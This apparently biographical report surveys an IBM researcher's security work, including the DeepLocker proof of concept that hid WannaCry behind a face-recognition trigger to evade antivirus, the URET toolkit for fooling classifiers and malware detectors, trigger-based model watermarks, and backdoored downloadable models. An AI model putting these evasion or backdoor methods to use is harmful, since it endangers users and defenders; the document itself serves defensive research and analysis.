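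Random inputs don't test much of a driver's code, because one request often depends on another. A program may have to open a device and receive an identifier first, and the driver will reject any later request that lacks it. SyzGen++ infers these dependencies so that the fuzzer can send requests in a sensible order. Weiteng Chen was the first author and Jang was eighth of nine. Kirat and Schales were also authors.

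The other paper, by William Blair, Araujo, Teryl Taylor and Jang, is about restricting the requests a program may make to the kernel. For example, a web service may need to open its settings file when it starts, but never again. If the system blocks such requests once the program no longer needs them, an attacker who takes over the program can do less with it.

In February 2025, Jang and his colleagues presented a paper, *JBomAudit*, at NDSS, a leading conference on network and system security. The Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2025) lists him fourth of six authors, after Yue Xiao, Kirat and Schales. Like ReDeBug, from his doctorate, *JBomAudit* addresses known flaws that survive in software because nobody realises the faulty code is there. ReDeBug looked for code that programmers had copied, while *JBomAudit* deals with the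 ready-made components they include.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of those components. A US executive order of May 2021 requires software developers to provide one. If researchers discover a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs are affected, but this works only if the lists are accurate.

In *JBomAudit*, Xiao, Kirat and colleagues checked this for Java software. They collected 47,042 SBOMs from Maven Central, a large public store of Java packages, and compared 25,882 of them with the corresponding programs. Their tool works out from the code which components a program uses, and which further components those rely on. It then looks for components that the SBOM omits or wrongly includes, and for errors in how it records the connections between them.

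About 31% of the SBOMs (7,907) left out at least one component that the program used directly, and about 75% (19,404) contained wrong entries. The omissions were more serious. Xiao and colleagues found that 4.97% of the missing components had known vulnerabilities, so security tools relying on the SBOMs would miss 507 vulnerabilities. The wrong entries would mostly waste developers' time, by sending them to fix 105 vulnerabilities in components that aren't there.

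These figures depend on the tool reading the programs correctly. As a partial check, Xiao and colleagues reported 52 missing and 26 incorrect components to the maintainers of 13 projects. Seven maintainers acknowledged the errors, and six of them had corrected their SBOMs by the time of the paper. The researchers also released the tool's code, and Xiao and Kirat presented it to open-source developers in *Trust but Verify* (2025).

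The study provides little information about other programming languages, because their developers hardly ever publish SBOMs. Xiao and colleagues found four SBOMs among 377,000 C and C++ projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

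## What has he done and said about the security risks of AI?

### DeepLocker

Malware that waits for a particular victim existed long before DeepLocker. The Stuxnet worm, for example, searched for industrial control systems from one manufacturer with a certain configuration. But the conditions for this kind of attack are normally stored in the program or its settings, where a skilled analyst can find them.

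DeepLocker works like ordinary software and conceals its harmful part until a neural network recognises the target. Inspecting a neural network rarely reveals what it has learned to recognise, so an analyst with a copy of the program would struggle to discover whom the attacker was after or what the attack would do.

For their demonstration at Black Hat in August 2018, Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin hid the ransomware WannaCry in a video-conferencing program and used one person's face as the trigger. They reported that antivirus engines and sandboxes didn't detect it. The team used only freely available AI tools, according to SecurityWeek. Stoecklin argued that attackers could do the same without developing any new technology.

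Stoecklin also wrote IBM's blog post explaining why it had built DeepLocker. IBM wanted to warn people that AI-powered attacks were coming, show that attackers could already get past common defences, and help defenders prepare. He compared the work to examining a virus to make a vaccine. DeepLocker was a laboratory proof of concept, and IBM hadn't seen anything like it in real attacks, though Stoecklin wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if someone was already using the method.

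He proposed several defences, including using AI-based detectors and relying less on fixed rules. Another was to monitor how an app behaves across many people's devices and flag any unexpected action. This suits DeepLocker because the target's machine would start behaving differently from others running the same app. He also recommended deception, meaning tricks that misdirect malware or make it shut down. IBM was already researching this, according to eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, and the team's Scarecrow software is one example.

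### How serious was the threat?

Ralf Benzmüller of the German antivirus company G DATA thought the research was valuable but the danger overstated. In G DATA's *Deeplocker* (2018), he pointed out that DeepLocker doesn't change what the ransomware does once it starts. The ransomware still has to encrypt many files, and security software that watches for this behaviour would stop it. Malware authors had also been hiding their code for over 30 years, often by packing it. If criminals adopted the new method, he expected antivirus companies to write signatures for its AI components.

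Stoecklin also recommended monitoring behaviour, so the two sides disagreed less than it might seem. IBM was mainly concerned with how little an analyst could learn before the attack began, while Benzmüller was mainly concerned with whether software could stop it afterwards. His argument is convincing for ransomware, which is conspicuous as soon as it starts running. It's weaker for a program that quietly copies a few documents, because that looks much more like normal use. Signatures may also be harder to write than he suggested. Kirat told eWEEK that many legitimate applications already contain machine learning models, so an antivirus program can't treat a program as suspicious just because it contains one.

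Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that he saw "absolutely no reason for panic". He argued that AI wouldn't invent substantially new hacking techniques and that existing defences could cope with its effects. This doesn't really answer IBM's case, since people, not AI, designed the DeepLocker attack and used a neural network for one part of it.

No well-documented attack since then seems to have worked the way DeepLocker did. Recent discussion has focused on a different use of AI, in which attackers ask language models to write or rewrite malicious code. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry in 2017, described his experiments with this in *AI malware*, published by the security company Expel. He found that language models tend to produce the most common way of doing something malicious, which antivirus software is most likely to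 catch. They made his work a little faster but didn't produce any technique he couldn't have found himself. Models have improved very quickly, so this last finding may already be out of date.

In an interview with Expel, Hutchins also dismissed the fear that AI will defeat antivirus software by constantly rewriting malware. He said attackers could do this before AI, and that rewriting makes little difference to software that watches what a program does. Benzmüller had made much the same argument about DeepLocker. The argument is stronger for rewritten malware, which an analyst can usually run and observe, than for a program that does nothing unusual until it finds its victim.

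### What has Jang said himself?

It's hard to tell how much of DeepLocker was Jang's work. IBM credits Kirat with leading the research, and the press mostly quoted Stoecklin, with some technical explanation from Kirat. Stoecklin mentions Jang in his blog post only as a fellow presenter. The ideas in the talk can fairly be attributed to all three, but the predictions and comparisons in the press coverage are Stoecklin's.

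Jang doesn't appear to have made any public statement about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or about how governments and companies should govern AI. His conference biographies describe his security research and contain no opinions on AI. IBM Research lists him among four speakers for a 2025 talk at the Open Source Summit, but the subject was JBomAudit, his team's study of component lists for Java software. The only evidence of his views on AI is therefore his work with other people, which deals with security in a fairly narrow sense, such as how someone might steal a model or fool it.

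### Watermarking neural networks

Training a good neural network takes a lot of data, computing power and expertise, so a finished model is worth stealing. A thief could copy one and sell access to it over the internet. The owner might suspect this but would have trouble proving it, because customers see only the model's answers.

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018), which Jang wrote with Zhang, Stoecklin, Molloy and three others, describes a way to prove that a service is using a copied model from its answers alone. The owner trains the original model on its normal data plus some examples with deliberately wrong labels. For example, the owner might stamp a logo on some photographs of cars and label them "aeroplane". The trained model still recognises ordinary cars, but it classifies cars with the logo as aeroplanes. The owner can then send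 stamped photographs to the suspicious service. An independently trained model would be unlikely to make the same mistake every time.

The team tried three kinds of watermark. The first added meaningful content, like the logo, to training images, the second used images unrelated to the model's task, and the third added a pattern of noise. They tested all three on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as cars and animals. The method identified the owner's models correctly in every case and had very little effect on normal performance. In TNW's *IBM came up with a watermark for neural networks* (2018), Stoecklin said that accuracy on the object images was 78.41% with a watermark and 78.6% without.

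A thief might try to remove a watermark by training the model further or by pruning it (deleting connections that contribute little), but the watermarks survived both. They also withstood model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training examples from the model, which might reveal the secret pattern.

An earlier method, published in 2017 by researchers at KDDI Research and Japan's National Institute of Informatics, required access to the stolen model's internal parameters. A thief is unlikely to provide that, so checking through ordinary queries was a real advance. But VentureBeat reported that the newer method doesn't work if the thief keeps the model offline, and doesn't protect against someone who reconstructs the model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. Stoecklin thought offline theft was less of a concern because the thief couldn't make money from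 it. That seems optimistic, since a company could profit from a stolen model without offering it to the public.

IBM patented the method in 2021. The patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, lists only Gu, Huang, Stoecklin and Zhang as inventors. Jang co-authored the paper, but IBM evidently didn't consider him an inventor of what it patented.

### URET: testing whether a classifier can be fooled

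In 2018 Jang's colleagues were protecting AI models from theft. His later work with Kevin Eykholt and Taesung Lee is about attackers who change a model's inputs without altering the model itself. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit that searches for adversarial examples. Jang was the fourth of its six authors, and DARPA funded the work.

If F is the model and x is an input, the attacker wants a small change T such that:

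F(T(x)) ≠ F(x)

Researchers already had good methods for attacking image models. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can slightly raise or lower some pixel values and still have an image. The attacker can also calculate which changes will affect the model's answer most. Most other data is harder to alter this way. A program may stop working after one careless change, and a choice between two types of loan can't be changed slightly.

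A further problem is that many models don't receive the original input. Other software first converts it to a list of numerical features, such as the length of a file or the number of digits in a web address. An attacker could calculate which feature values would fool the model, then find that no real file or address has them.

URET changes the original input instead. The user specifies which changes are allowed, and URET treats every possible input as a point on a graph, linking two points when an allowed change turns one into the other. It starts at the original input and searches for a path to one the model gets wrong. The full graph would usually be too large to build, so URET explores it a few steps at a time. In the most thorough setting, it tries every allowed change, scores the results by how far they push the model from its original answer, keeps the best few and repeats. Faster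 settings estimate which changes will help without trying them all.

Eykholt and colleagues first tested this on five models that approve or reject mortgage applications. They allowed at most two changes, to fields such as the length of the loan or the applicant's age, gender or race. The thorough search reversed the decision for every application tested on three of the models, 92% on the fourth and 58% on the fifth. Random changes succeeded in 14% to 38% of cases. The successful searches needed barely more than one change on average. Applicants can't change some of these details, so the results are better evidence that the models were fragile than that people could cheat them. If changing someone's race or gender can be enough to reverse a decision, the models may also be unfair.

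The second test used a classifier for website domain names. Some malware generates large numbers of random-looking names to find the server that controls it, and the classifier is designed to distinguish these from ordinary ones. It was 93% accurate on normal test data. When URET could add, delete or replace up to three characters, its edits produced a wrong classification 85% of the time, compared with 23% for random edits.

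Eykholt and colleagues also attacked the same classifier indirectly. They used an image-style attack to calculate feature values that would fool it, then had URET search for a name with similar values. The success rate fell to 56%, and the search took about 23 seconds per name instead of 0.4. They thought this was probably because some of the target values didn't correspond to any possible name.

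The most useful result is about adversarial training, a defence in which developers include altered inputs in a model's training data so that it learns to handle them. The table compares three versions of the domain-name classifier.

| Training | Accuracy on normal names | Accuracy on altered names |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
| With altered feature values | 82% | 29% |
| With real altered names from URET | 92% | 45% |

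Training on real altered names worked better and didn't reduce accuracy on normal ones. But the best version still got more than half of the altered names wrong, so URET is better at finding this weakness than fixing it.

The last test used malware, the subject of Jang's doctorate. Eykholt and colleagues took 93 malicious programs that a classifier had labelled correctly and used URET to make changes designed to keep them working. The altered versions of 38 programs fooled the classifier. The researchers then submitted those 38 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 60 antivirus products. The average detection rate was 58%, down from 82% for the originals, and one product caught only 6%. The researchers hadn't designed the changes to fool these products, so the lower rate suggests that an attacker could practise on a freely available classifier and then use the results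 against others. But the sample was small, and some of the products rely partly on signatures, which a change to a file can break without fooling any AI.

IBM made URET public, although the tool could also help attackers. Another research group had built a similar tool and shared it only with academics. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged the risk but argued that criminals could develop such tools anyway, and that secrecy would mainly hold back people working on defences. This is the closest Jang has come to publishing a position on how to handle dangerous AI research, though he shares it with five co-authors. The argument resembles IBM's justification for DeepLocker.

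IBM later obtained patents on this line of work. Patent Leaderboard lists one from June 2025 for a "graph exploration framework for adversarial example generation", with Jang and four of his URET co-authors as inventors. Another, from April 2025, is about robustness certification, which aims to prove that no alteration within a given limit can change a model's answer. A search for adversarial examples like URET's can't prove this, because it may miss one that exists.

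### The AI supply chain

Companies often download an AI model that someone else trained on data that others collected. An attacker who tampers with any part of this supply chain can affect everyone who uses the resulting model. IBM had described a similar danger when it told SecurityWeek that attackers could spread DeepLocker through popular software, as they had spread other malware through the maintenance program CCleaner.

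Security staff still lack good ways to check models. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) describes an industry meeting in September 2024 where participants agreed unanimously that securing the supply chain of large language models should be a priority. One pointed out that there was no established way to confirm that a downloaded model came from its supposed author and that nobody had altered it. Another open problem was how to keep attackers from uploading models with backdoors, hidden responses that the attacker can trigger later. IBM's watermark is a similar hidden response planted by the model's owner. It survived further training and pruning, and a malicious backdoor might too, so a company can't assume that adapting a downloaded model will make it safe.

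Part of the proposed solution is an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, which extends the software component lists that Jang's team studied in JBomAudit. It records where a model's training data came from, how developers built and tested the model, and which other models and software it depends on. In an article for the industry group SAFECode, Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft includes file hashes among an AIBOM's contents. A user can hash a downloaded model and compare the result with the published value to see if anyone has altered it. This check won't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the developer calculated the hash.

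IBM supports the idea. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* announced that the company had published machine-readable information about its Granite 4.0 language models and their training data. Most developers describe their models in ordinary documents with no common format, which makes automatic checks difficult. IBM argued that structured records would help a company find out which models and datasets an attack had affected. It called the Granite release a first step and acknowledged that the models didn't yet have a full AIBOM. The article doesn't mention Jang or show that his team worked on the release.

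Jang's team has published surprisingly little directly about the AI supply chain, given its name. The most relevant study, JBomAudit, covers ordinary Java software, where it found many incomplete component lists. Developers could easily make similar mistakes in an AIBOM, and these might be harder to catch because nobody can reliably reconstruct a full list of training data from a finished model. Users would have to rely much more on what the developer chose to disclose.
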